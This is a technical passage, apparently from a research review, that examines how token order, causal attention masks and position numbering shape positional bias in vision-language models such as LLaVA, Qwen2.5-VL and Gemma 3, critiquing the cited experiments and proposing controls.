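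Zhao and colleagues ran relevant comparisons, although for another purpose. Their method numbers each patch by its horizontal plus vertical distance from the nearest corner, so the numbers run from 0 at the corners to 22 in the centre. They also tried measuring from the centre, which reverses the numbers, and from the centre and corners together, which gives the highest numbers to a diamond that joins the midpoints of the four sides.

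| Numbering | Different position numbers | Region nearest the question | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raster | 576 | Bottom right | 79.8% |
| Reversed raster | 576 | Top left | 76.6% |
| Concentric | 12 | Centre | 86.5% |
| From the corners | 23 | Centre | 86.5% |
| From the centre | 23 | Corners | 81.2% |
| From the centre and corners | 12 | Diamond between them | 81.2% |

(The paper gives 526 numbers for the two raster orders, presumably a misprint, since LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens.)

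The two schemes with 23 numbers shorten the distances equally, but the one that puts the centre near the question scored 5.3 points higher. The gap is the same between the two schemes with 12 numbers. Shorter distances improved on raster order by 6.7 points when the centre was close to the question, but by only 1.4 points when it was far away. These figures suggest that most of the improvement depends on which part of the image is nearest the question, and fairly little on how near the image is as a whole.

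This fits the idea that the remedy works by matching the architecture to the way people take photographs, but doesn't prove it. The mask in the corner scheme also follows the position numbers, so the centre may benefit from being close to the question or from being able to draw on the rest of the image. The corner scheme added 3.4 points to LLaVA-1.5 13B but only 1.4 to InternVL-7B, which had a slightly lower baseline.

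*C^2ROPE* (2026) likewise describes both the concentric and the corner scheme as directing the question's attention towards the centre of the image. The paper proposes a different position encoding for models that answer questions about 3D scenes from several views. This encoding spread attention more evenly over the visual tokens and did best in the paper's comparison on SQA3D, a benchmark of such questions. Favouring the centre may be less useful for these questions, since the object asked about need not be in the middle of any view.

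Tests with pasted objects are fairer than tests with photographs, because the experimenter controls how often an object appears in each place. Xing and colleagues built such a test with more than two million samples that vary the position and size of objects. They report that the concentric model beat LLaVA-1.5 consistently across positions and sizes. If so, the gain can't come only from the centre, but it could still come from the extra context that the new mask gives to patches in the upper rows, or from the shorter distances between tokens.

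## Changing token order and position numbers in a trained model

Xing and colleagues had to train a separate model for each token order. Editing the token sequence in a trained model, after the encoder and projector, takes much less compute. The image, the weights and the content of each visual token stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from the edit. But the model has never processed such a sequence, and some of the change may only be disruption caused by the unfamiliar input.

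### Shuffled tokens

Qi and colleagues tested one model, LLaVA-1.5 7B from 2023. They randomly shuffled its visual tokens, which gives each token a new index and a new position number, and measured accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions about | Raster order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Photographs in general | 78.20% | 77.35% |
| POPE | Whether a named object is present | 87.30% | 87.10% |
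| GQA | Objects, their properties and relations | 61.36% | 58.62% |
| CV-Bench 2D | Counting and spatial relations | 56.59% | 56.26% |

Qi and colleagues concluded that the decoder treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens" whose order hardly matters. However, another of their experiments suggests that these benchmarks test this poorly. They retrained the model with the 576 visual tokens averaged down to 256, 64, 16 and 1. Even with one token, scores on POPE, GQA and CV-Bench 2D fell by at most 8.5 per cent. One averaged vector can't hold much detail about where things are, so many of the questions must be answerable without that detail. They acknowledge this possibility.

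They therefore built their own test of 3,000 questions about simple coloured shapes, such as which colour is at the bottom of the image. According to Cui and colleagues, a 2026 version of *Beyond Semantics* found that shuffling sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without such shortcuts. The decoder does seem to use token order when layout is the only clue.

Qi and colleagues attribute the small losses on ordinary benchmarks to the length of the visual token vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, these vectors have lengths of about 10 to 1,000, compared with about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. Attention scores grow with the lengths of the query and key, so such long vectors would give visual tokens very large scores and most of the attention. They argue that the model learns in training to scale these scores down, which leaves visual tokens with attention weights so small that their positions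 have little effect on the output.

This explanation has some problems. A longer key multiplies the difference between the scores at two positions by the same factor as the scores themselves, so length alone doesn't hide the effect of position. Vicuna, the decoder in LLaVA-1.5, also rescales every token's vector to a standard size before computing queries and keys, which removes most of the difference in length. Length could still matter because each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and an output of a given size barely changes the direction of a very long vector. Visual tokens may therefore pass through many layers without picking up much information about their order.

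Experiments with shortened vectors give the explanation some support. When Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual token vectors scaled to the length of text token vectors, accuracy rose from 56.6 to 59.3 per cent on the coloured shapes and from 56.6 to 59.9 per cent on CV-Bench 2D. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points on questions that identify an object by colour and ask about its absolute position, but fell by 1.6 points on questions about the relative position of shapes. Shuffling the retrained model's tokens would test the explanation more directly, because if shorter vectors make the decoder use order more, shuffling should lower accuracy more than it did in the original model.

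### What survives a shuffle

A shuffled token keeps its vector, which may still contain information about the token's original place in the image. Cui and colleagues measured how much three recent models depend on this information when they answer questions about left and right. They used questions that the model had answered correctly for both the original photograph and its mirror image, then mirrored one source of position information at a time and counted how many answers changed.

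| Model | Encoder's position code mirrored | Decoder's position numbers mirrored | Token order mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| InternVL3 2B | 88.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

(The 2.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL covers all 383 questions, including those it got wrong.)

The first column overstates how precisely the answers follow the encoder's code. Shifting the code by half the image's width, which does not mirror it, also changed about 80 per cent of answers. With only two options, any changed answer becomes the opposite one. The other two columns are more informative because so little changed. The result for position numbers is strongest in InternVL3, where mirroring them changed the rotation angles by 0.32 radians on average, far more than in Qwen2.5-VL.

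The decoder may still be able to use token order when it lacks better position information. After Cui and colleagues removed the horizontal part of the encoder's position code, accuracy on left-right questions fell to about 50 per cent. Mirroring the token order and position numbers together then changed about 30 per cent of answers in both Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 2B, among the fewer than 50 questions per model that still met the original condition. In another test, they cut each image into two tiles and had InternVL3 encode them separately, without a thumbnail. Swapping the tiles in the sequence lowered accuracy from 66.7 to 63.0 per cent.

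Reversing the order of the rows had a larger effect, changing 18.7 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers about above and below, although each token kept its position number. This may be partly because reversing the rows moves tokens much farther along the sequence than mirroring the columns does. Cui and colleagues could not establish that the model uses row order to distinguish above from below, because shifting or shuffling the rows also changed more than 11 per cent of the answers that had been right for both the original and the upside-down image.

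These questions are all about how two objects are arranged, so they don't test whether token order affects how well a model recognises each object. A model could determine that a cup is on the left entirely from the encoder's vectors and still recognise the cup more reliably when the cup's tokens come early in the sequence.

A complete shuffle is also harder in some newer models. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* describes how Qwen3-VL adds features from the middle of the encoder to the first few layers of the decoder. Shuffling only the initial tokens would leave these added features in their original order.

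### An accuracy map before and after

Average accuracy can't show whether a shuffle changed the positional bias. That requires a map of accuracy by position before and after the shuffle, which neither Qi's team nor Cui's made.

Randomly shuffling the tokens many times gives those in every cell early and late indices equally often, so the order term in the additive model averages out to the same value everywhere. Any unevenness left in the map would come from the encoder or the framing statistics of the training photographs. For example, LLaVA-NeXT was 14 percentage points more accurate in the top row than in the bottom row when finding one matching picture among nine. If repeated shuffling closed that gap, token order would be the likely cause. The test would also need composites without a match.

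He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *VidLaDA*. They took the visual tokens with the longest vectors, which they assumed carry the most information, and moved them as a group to different points in the sequence. Each token kept its position number, so the move changed only which tokens could attend to which. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, a related 2024 model, scored lower on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, when the group was in the middle or at the end. A model without a causal mask scored about the same wherever the group was.

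This seems to conflict with Xing's pilot, in which the model trained in raster order did better on objects low in the image, whose tokens come late. The results are compatible if the mask favours early tokens and the position numbers favour late ones, as Wu et al.'s theory allows. He et al. held the position numbers fixed, whereas Xing's team probably reversed them along with the token order. However, the longest vectors may not belong to the objects the questions ask about, and an overall MME score does not show how accuracy varies across the image.

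Models can also learn to work with random orders. *Random Wins All* (2026) trained LLaVA-style models with a new random order of visual tokens in every decoder layer, keeping the position encoding aligned with the tokens, and reports better scores on every benchmark it used. The random orders that lowered scores in *Pts3D-LLM* seem to have changed the position encoding too, which may explain the different results. *Pts3D-LLM* also found that grouping tokens by object and moving them to the end of the sequence, near the question, improved object descriptions by 3.4 per cent. Either the grouping or the shorter distance to the question could be responsible.

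### One position number for the whole image

Zhu and colleagues changed the position numbers but kept the token order and the mask. Their method, Balanced Position Assignment (September 2025), gives every visual token the first one's position number, so all patches are the same distance from the question. *MouSi* (2024) had already described giving all the visual tokens of an image one shared number, to use fewer of a model's position numbers.

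Zhu and colleagues applied the change to trained models without retraining them and repeated the nine-picture test. The table gives the average accuracy and the variance across the nine cells, in squared percentage points.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 64.95% | 96.41% | 54.90 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 70.82% | 93.78% | 16.79 | 9.97 |
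| Gemma 3 12B | 82.04% | 92.08% | 8.75 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.49% | 81.28% | 1.74 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 81.96% | 82.48% | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The variance of 9.97 for LLaVA-v1.6 is probably a mistake. It depends on an accuracy of 84.47 per cent in one cell, but the published average is correct only if that accuracy is 94.47 per cent, which would make the variance 0.58.

The variances are smaller partly because accuracies are closer to 100 per cent. Gemma 3 was weakest in the right-hand column, which trailed the other two by 0.37 in log-odds before the change and 0.31 after. Most of the fall in its variance therefore came from its higher average accuracy.

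LLaVA-NeXT's map really did become even. Its top row had been 0.61 higher than its bottom row in log-odds, and afterwards the two were almost equal. At the new average, the original gap would have been about 2 percentage points, more than ten times the standard error of a single cell.

### Better matching or more "yes" answers?

Zhu and colleagues concluded that unequal position numbers had caused the bias. The LLaVA-NeXT result fits this conclusion well because the map became flat while the causal mask stayed in place. However, Zhu and colleagues later attributed the bias to the mask.

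The change may instead have made the model answer "yes" more often, which was the right answer for every composite. One would expect a flat map at 96 per cent if the answer had almost stopped depending on the image. It is also surprising that LLaVA-NeXT overtook Qwen2.5-VL 32B by more than 14 points without further training, using position numbers absent from its training. Gemma 3's answers still depend on the image, since it remained weaker on the right.

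The deciding control is to ask the same question about composites with no matching picture, with the ordinary position numbers and again with the shared one. Zhu and colleagues report no such composites. Suppose LLaVA-NeXT wrongly answered "yes" to 30 per cent of them before the change. The possible outcomes would then look like this:

| | "Yes" with a match | "Yes" without a match | Sensitivity d′ |
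|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 65% | 30% | 0.91 |
| After, if matching improved | 96% | 30% | 2.3 |
| After, if "yes" became the habit | 96% | 94% | 0.2 |

Only the first column of numbers comes from the experiment. The experimenter would need near misses in each cell to find out whether sensitivity also became even across the image.

Balanced Position Assignment makes all image tokens equally distant from the question, but it also brings them closer to it. LLaVA-NeXT turns a composite into about 2,880 visual tokens, so the first one is normally thousands of positions from the question. With a shared position number, every token is about as close as the last one used to be. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the shared number but starting the question about 1,440 positions later, roughly the original average distance. If the map stayed flat and the yes-rate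 fell back towards 65 per cent, equal distances would explain the flat map and short distances would explain the extra "yes" answers.

The Qwen results don't help much to decide between these explanations, because the change had little to correct in that model. Qwen2.5-VL already numbers patches by row and column, so its distances were probably a few dozen at most, and its accuracy was fairly even before the change.

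Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned several models with the shared number on 10,000 examples. The fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.6 correctly answered all of MME's questions about whether an object exists, and the correct answer to half of them is "no". A model with a shared number can therefore learn to answer "no", but this result doesn't show how often the model without fine-tuning answered "no" in the nine-picture test.

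They also trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with the shared number. This model scored 52.1 per cent on HallusionBench, a test of misleading images, compared with 48.3 per cent for the standard model. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, it scored 34.4 per cent and the standard model 35.2 per cent. The decoder evidently needs little position information from its own numbering on such benchmarks, which agrees with the small losses Qi and colleagues found after shuffling.

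### Attention to a blank image

A blank image has no content to attend to, so uneven attention to it might reveal a model's positional preferences. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025; not the team behind Balanced Position Assignment) gave models a white image and asked for a detailed description. In LLaVA-1.5, attention rose along the raster order and was highest near the bottom right, which matches what Xing and colleagues had reported. In mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT, attention was irregular, with peaks in seemingly arbitrary places. Attention therefore does not decline steadily with distance in all models that use raster order.

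Their remedy, uniform attention calibration, uses the blank image as a baseline. If Ã is the list of attention weights on the visual tokens of the blank image, the calibration matrix is

W = average(Ã) / Ã

with the division done separately for each token. For any other image with attention weights A, the calibrated weights are

A′ = W × A

again token by token. A token that gets half the average attention on the blank image has its weight doubled on every other image. Here is an invented example with four visual tokens, where text tokens receive the rest of the attention:

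| Token | Blank image (Ã) | Multiplier (W) | Photograph (A) | Calibrated (A′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.40 | | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Tokens 0 and 3 get equal attention in the photograph. But for token 0 this is twice its baseline and for token 3 only half, so after calibration token 0 has four times the weight. The total attention on the image also rises from 0.30 to 0.40. A benefit from calibration could therefore come from more attention to the image as a whole and not from a fairer distribution. (The paper's notation leaves open whether the matrix multiplies the final weights, as here, or the scores from which the model computes them.)

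In LLaVA-1.5, calibration raised the F1 score on the three versions of POPE from 89.3 to 90.2, from 85.8 to 87.6 and from 80.8 to 83.7. These scores are about as good as those from concentric ordering, which requires retraining. They are averages over whole photographs, so they don't show whether accuracy became more even across the image.

### Attention weight and use of information

A token's contribution to the output of an attention layer is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.03, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.05.

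Such tokens are common and are called attention sinks. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that visual tokens with very high attention weights have unusually small value vectors. In one example, removing these tokens before the first layer freed 0.053 of the attention, of which 0.051 moved to similar sink tokens in the text before the image. The removed tokens seem to have been absorbing spare attention. *See What You Are Told* (2025) blocked the text tokens from attending to visual sinks, measured what the sinks add to the model's internal vectors, and concluded that these tokens carry little meaning and that the decoder treats them much as language models treat commas and line breaks. Some of the arbitrary peaks on the blank image could be sinks of this kind, in which case they would not show where the model recognises objects best.

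Information also moves between tokens from layer to layer, so the attention weights in one layer don't show where that information originated. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, tried to trace each token's influence through the whole network. When InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, described a black image, fewer than 10 per cent of its image tokens had more than half of the total influence. The imbalance is not confined to raw attention weights. But InstructBLIP condenses an image into 32 tokens that don't correspond to particular patches, so this result can't show which parts of the image had the most influence.

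Xing's pilot is a further reason for caution, because its raster-order model performed poorly along the bottom row of the image, close to where LLaVA-1.5's attention is highest when the image is blank.

The encoder can also make attention to a blank image uneven, because CLIP's position embeddings give each patch of a white image a different vector. Fazli and colleagues warn that forcing attention to be uniform can therefore distort visual information, and they apply only part of the correction. Calibration may reduce differences that the encoder introduced and the decoder has learned to use.

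Qwen2.5-VL would allow a cleaner test. Its encoder has no such embeddings, so a uniform image reaches the decoder as identical copies of one vector, as *Replay Before You Reply* explains. In the decoder's first layer, the keys for these copies can differ only in their rotation, so any unevenness in the question's attention to them must come from the position numbers. From the second layer on, the causal mask can also make the copies differ, because each has attended to a different number of earlier tokens. Comparing the first layer with later ones, with and without a shared position number, would show how much of the uneven attention comes from the position numbers and how much from the mask.

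## Tests of the causal mask

The causal mask could favour one part of an image even if distance from the question made no difference. Suppose an image has three patches, and every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, the first visual token holds content from only the first patch, the second holds half of each of the first two patches, and the last holds a third of each patch. If the question then attends equally to all three tokens, 61 per cent of what reaches it comes from the first patch, 28 per cent from the second and 11 per cent from the last. Without the mask, each patch would contribute a third.

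The first patch therefore has the most influence on the question, although its token has the least context. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the mask as a graph with an arrow wherever one token can attend to another, and in which information flow favours early positions. For objects in the top rows of an image, the extra influence and the missing context have opposing effects. The example exaggerates both, because real attention is not uniform and each layer adds its output to a token's old vector instead of replacing it.

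### Separating the mask from the position numbers

An experimenter can keep or remove the mask between visual tokens, and can give those tokens distinct position numbers or a single shared one. If the mask is removed and the position number is shared, the decoder treats all visual tokens alike, so shuffling them would not change any answer. Any remaining unevenness in the accuracy map would have to come from the vectors that enter the decoder, or from what the decoder has learned about them.

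Most of the studies remove the mask but leave the position numbers distinct. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) removes it between separate images. Three studies remove it within one image: *From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026), *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Google built Gemma 3 without a mask between image tokens (Ji, *Gemma explained*, 2025). For text, *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) changes both the mask and the positions by letting documents attend to each other and assigning their positions by importance instead of by their order in the prompt.

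| | Distinct position numbers | Numbers equal or independent of order |
|---|---|---|
| Mask kept | Ordinary LLaVA and Qwen models; the 2026 remedy of Zhu and colleagues, which adds context to each token | Balanced Position Assignment in LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-v1.6 |
| Mask removed | Tian and colleagues (between images only); Wu, Kim and Akata; Kim and colleagues; Pei and colleagues; Gemma 3 | Balanced Position Assignment in Gemma 3; *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (between documents only) |

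Concentric causal attention fits none of the cells, because it replaces the mask and the position numbers with new ones that are still uneven.

### Ten pictures in a row

Tian and colleagues used VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs in which the same question, such as how many cats there are, often appears with many pictures. They showed a model 5, 10, 15 or 20 pictures that shared a question and asked it to list one answer per picture. For each number of pictures, they collected 1,000 examples, then shuffled the pictures in each one four times to make 5,000.

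OpenFlamingo, a 2023 model, was right about the first of ten pictures 51.8 per cent of the time and about the last 59.7 per cent of the time. With twenty pictures, it was right 36.8 per cent of the time about the first and 50.2 per cent about the last, where guessing would give 34.5 per cent. Two open models from 2024, Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, also did best on the last pictures. GPT-4o did worst on the middle pictures.

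The researchers then replaced the causal mask between pictures in two ways, without retraining. Isolated attention stops each picture's tokens from attending to other pictures, while bidirectional attention lets them attend to all the others. Conference slides by Tian and colleagues show the results for Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with ten pictures, where both replacements made accuracy much more even across positions but lowered it overall, with a larger drop under isolated attention.

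Isolated attention removes context and bidirectional attention adds it, but each gives every picture the same amount. The position numbers stayed distinct throughout. This is good evidence that the unequal context caused most of the bias, and that unequal distances do little on their own. The order of the answers can't be the main cause either, because the model wrote its answer about the last picture last under all three masks.

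Part of the evening-out could still be a side effect of doing worse everywhere. The team's own remedy, soft attention, makes this less likely because it evened out accuracy while raising it at most positions. It mixes the two masks,

M = (1 − σ) × causal + σ × bidirectional

where each mask has a 1 for a permitted pair of tokens and a 0 for a forbidden one. Tian and colleagues applied it in every second layer and chose σ for each task using 32 examples. On BLINK, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the average accuracy of Idefics2 rose from 46.9 to 48.6 per cent. The share of answers that differed between the best and worst picture orders fell from 41.6 to 12.4 per cent.

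Mixing the two masks works better than using either alone. Accuracy averaged over six benchmarks is 54.8 per cent at σ = 0.5, compared with 52.9 per cent at both σ = 0 and σ = 1. A model trained with a causal mask may benefit from some extra context but handle a complete change of mask less well.

### From several pictures to one

These results apply only partly to positions within a single image. The encoder processes each image separately, so the first image's tokens enter the decoder with no information about the others. Within a single untiled image, every patch has already attended to every other patch in the encoder. The mask therefore withholds much more information from an early image than from an early patch.

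The distances are also longer, since ten pictures at 576 tokens each span 5,760 positions in the sequence, ten times as many as the image in LLaVA-1.5. Tian and colleagues changed only the attention between pictures. Within each picture, the top-left token still could not attend to any other patch, so their results don't show how the mask affects the top and bottom of one image.

It is also unclear why more context should help in their task, since a model can count the cats in one picture without seeing the others. Perhaps later pictures' tokens carry information that helps the decoder tell the pictures apart. If so, the benefit might disappear with only one picture.

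### Removing the mask within one image

Wu, Kim and Akata trained six models with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, one for each combination of three encoders and two masks. One mask was fully causal, and the other let visual tokens attend to each other in both directions but kept the text causal. Each model used the same mask in both stages of training, so none was tested with an unfamiliar mask. However, the decoder, Vicuna, had already been trained on text with a causal mask.

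To find out what each visual token represented, they froze the models and trained a linear classifier on the tokens in each decoder layer. The classifier predicted which of 150 classes, such as wall, sky or bed, each patch belonged to in images from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. The table shows its accuracy on the first three patches for the models with a CLIP encoder.

| Patch | Causal mask | Attention both ways | Difference |
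|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (top-left corner) | 61.95% | 76.30% | +14.35 |
| 1 | 68.51% | 79.33% | +10.82 |
| 2 | 70.69% | 79.31% | +8.62 |

The validation set has 2,000 images, so the standard error of the largest difference is only about 1.4 points. The corner token does worse under the causal mask even though it already contains information from the whole image after the encoder. Both models received the same patches, so the contents of the top-left corner can't explain the difference.

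Another experiment suggests that neighbours help because the model uses correctly classed patches to correct mistaken ones. In images where the model had mistaken patches of ceiling for sky, blocking attention to the patches it had correctly classed as ceiling caused more of the mistakes to survive into the later layers. Blocking attention to the patches classed as sky sped up the corrections. A token that can attend to few other patches has fewer chances to be corrected this way.

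However, the disadvantage faded quickly over the first 50 patches, or about two rows of the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the top-left ninth of an image contains 64 tokens, including the first eight in the sequence. A shortage of context that affects so few tokens is unlikely to produce a large difference between the top and bottom thirds of an accuracy map.

This may not hold for every encoder. Wu, Kim and Akata also measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions at the best-performing decoder layer. Removing the mask raised the overlap by only 0.4 points with CLIP and 0.3 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. With SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions, the overlap rose from 35.4 to 41.3. A gain that large probably involves more than a few corner patches, but the patch-by-patch comparison covers only the CLIP models. Differences between training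 runs may also contribute, since the overlap measured at the projector's output, before the decoder applies its mask, differed by up to 2.4 points between models with the same encoder.

Removing the mask changed the models' answers much less. With CLIP, accuracy rose from 86.8 to 86.9 per cent on POPE and from 62.6 to 62.7 on GQA. With SigLIP, the score on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in photographs, rose from 50.2 to 53.6, but the VizWiz score fell from 58.2 to 53.3.

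Kim and colleagues found modest gains with newer decoders from the Qwen2.5 family. They first gave visual tokens their own weights for computing queries, keys and values, then also removed the mask between those tokens. Removing the mask raised the average score on charts and writing by 1.4 points in both the 3B and the 7B model. On POPE, the 3B model's score fell from 87.1 to 86.0 per cent, while the 7B model's rose from 86.6 to 86.8.

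They also trained models in which visual tokens could not attend to anything inside the decoder. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, the average fell from 39.3 to 24.9 per cent for the 3B model and from 45.0 to 40.8 per cent for the 7B model. These models would be useful for studying positional bias because the causal mask has no effect on tokens that never attend to others. Any effect of token order left in the models' accuracy maps would have to come from the position numbers.

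Pei and colleagues let visual tokens in a trained LLaVA model attend to later visual tokens, without retraining the model. Its score rose from 16.2 to 16.7 on describing changes between pictures and from 16.6 to 18.1 on describing relations between them. The scores are low, but the model could evidently handle the new mask, unlike LLaVA-1.5 when Cheng's team changed only the mask between answer options.

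None of the three teams measured how answer accuracy varied with an object's location. Running Xing's pasted-object test on the six models that Wu, Kim and Akata trained would fill this gap. If the causal mask causes a difference in accuracy between the top and bottom of the image, that difference should shrink in the models without the mask. Comparing the three encoders would show whether the remaining variation across locations depends on the encoder.

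### From position numbers to the mask

In the February 2026 revision of *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu and colleagues attributed the bias to the causal mask instead of position numbers, their earlier explanation. They argued against distance as the cause partly by testing Qwen2.5-VL on composites at several resolutions, which changes the number of visual tokens and the distances between them. The map's pattern stayed much the same, and at lower resolutions the bias was even stronger in the places farthest from the question.

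This result is evidence against a simple decline with distance, since longer distances should have made the bias worse. It is consistent with the causal mask as the cause, because a patch halfway down the image can attend to about half of the visual tokens at any resolution. But a bias from the encoder or the training photographs could also persist when the resolution changes.

The paper's new remedy, Adaptive Global Context Injection, computes a shared average of the image and adds it to each visual token, with a weight for each token. This gives early tokens some information about the whole image before the decoder starts. After fine-tuning with this addition on 10,000 examples (about 156 training steps), Qwen2.5-VL 72B's average accuracy on the nine-picture test rose from 70.12 to 86.11 per cent, and the variance across the nine cells fell from 0.95 to 0.12.

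The original model had little positional bias to remove. With 10,000 questions per cell, sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 0.21 at 70 per cent accuracy and 0.12 at 86 per cent. The original map therefore had a real spread of slightly less than one point around its average, compared with more than seven points for LLaVA-NeXT. The fine-tuned model's map varies no more than sampling error would produce. But the main change was a 16-point rise in average accuracy, which is not a change in positional bias.

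The correct answer in this test is always "yes", so the rise could again come from a greater readiness to agree. The 72B model started 12 points below the 7B version, which suggests that the larger model was more reluctant to say "yes". Results on POPE, where half the correct answers are "no", ease this concern about the method somewhat, but they are for smaller models. The table gives approximate yes-rates calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

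| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 84.5% | 87% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with the shared average | 87.0% | 87% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.9% | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with the shared average | 91.0% | 88% | 6% |

Neither model became more likely to answer "yes" on these questions, and Qwen3-VL (2025) became better at telling present objects from absent ones. Fine-tuning might have produced these results without the shared average. Zhu and colleagues don't report a control model fine-tuned on the same examples with its visual tokens unmodified. That control is needed to attribute either the higher accuracy or the more even map to the remedy.

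Even a successful control would support their diagnosis only indirectly, because the remedy leaves the mask in place. They prove in their appendix that a token and the shared average together carry at least as much information about the answer as the token alone, provided the original token can be recovered. This holds whatever makes the decoder prefer some tokens. For example, if position numbers made the question tokens attend mostly to the bottom rows, adding the average to those rows would still pass on some information about the top.

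A lack of context also fails to explain the direction of the bias in the LLaVA models. It should make the top row the weakest, but LLaVA-NeXT was most accurate there. If its thumbnail comes first in the sequence, as in the arrangement that Li and Zhang analysed, every token of the detailed grid, including those in the top row, can also attend to a small copy of the whole image. The greater influence of early tokens would explain the top row's accuracy better, but extra context would not obviously correct that influence.

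Adding the average to only some tokens would test more directly whether early tokens lack context. If they do, adding it to the top rows should help much more than adding it to the bottom rows, whose tokens can already attend to nearly the whole image.

### Gemma 3, a model without the mask

Gemma 3, released in 2025, is a natural comparison. Ji, who works at Google, explains that its decoder uses bidirectional attention for image tokens and causal attention for text, and displays the mask. The Gemma 3 decoder layer in MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, also accepts a bidirectional mask.

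The encoder divides each 896-by-896-pixel image into 64 by 64 patches, and the projector averages these in four-by-four blocks to give 256 visual tokens. Five of every six decoder layers limit attention to a window of 1,024 tokens, but one image and a short question fit inside it. Every image token can therefore attend to all the others, and the question tokens can attend to every image token.

The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B on the nine-picture test in the September 2025 version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, averaged by row and column. (As before, this assumes that the paper numbers the cells row by row.)

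| Position numbers | Top | Middle row | Bottom | Left | Middle column | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 82.8% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 78.2% |
| One shared number | 92.4% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 90.5% |

With ordinary position numbers, the top and bottom rows are equally accurate and the middle row is only 1.2 points better. A gradual effect of distance would have made accuracy differ between the rows, so the position numbers seem to produce little bias here without a mask. The even rows are also consistent with the mask causing the vertical differences in other models. But Gemma 3 also differs from the LLaVA models in its encoder, decoder and training data, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B has equally even rows with the mask.

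The right-hand column is more informative. It is 6.2 points below the left, and the causal mask can't be responsible because Gemma 3 doesn't have it. Gemma 3's map is also more uneven than that of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which has the mask. A clear positional bias therefore doesn't require the causal mask.

Balanced Position Assignment also rules out the position numbers as the cause. When all the visual tokens in Gemma 3 share one position number, the decoder's treatment of them doesn't depend on their order. The right-hand column is still more than two points below the others, and the gap is almost as large in log-odds as before. If the cells run down the columns instead, the bottom row is weak rather than the right-hand column, but token order can't explain that either.

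The projector's averaging doesn't favour either side, because the borders between pictures fall symmetrically across the 16 columns of tokens. The remaining possible causes are the encoder, the projector's learned weights and whatever the decoder learned from its training images and captions. The result is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the decoder's position numbers cause the bias, or with their later conclusion that the mask causes it. Their 2026 version tests Gemma 3n instead of Gemma 3.

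All of this assumes that Zhu and colleagues ran Gemma 3 with its intended mask, which a software setting could have changed. Shuffling the visual tokens while giving them all the same position number would be an easy way to check. If there is no causal mask among those tokens, the shuffle should change no answers except in rare ties decided by rounding.

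## Vision encoders tested without a language model

Token order can't explain Gemma 3's weakness on the right of the nine-picture grid. One way to look for other causes is to test an image encoder without a decoder. A CLIP-style image encoder has no causal mask and doesn't depend on patch order, so if it recognises a dog better in one part of the image than in another, the mask and raster order can't be the reason.

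The remaining possible causes are the learned position embeddings, the training photographs and the pooling step, in which CLIP condenses the whole image into a single vector and may give too little weight to some parts of it. These causes overlap because the encoder learns both the embeddings and the pooling from the photographs.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing vectors. Its text encoder turns each candidate caption into a vector t, its image encoder turns the image into a vector x, and the caption with the highest cosine similarity wins:

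similarity = x · t / (|x| |t|)

In most transformer versions, x comes from the class token, an extra token that attends to all the patches. LLaVA passes the patch vectors to its decoder instead of this token, so a bias in x doesn't necessarily affect a vision-language model.

### One object in the middle or at the edge

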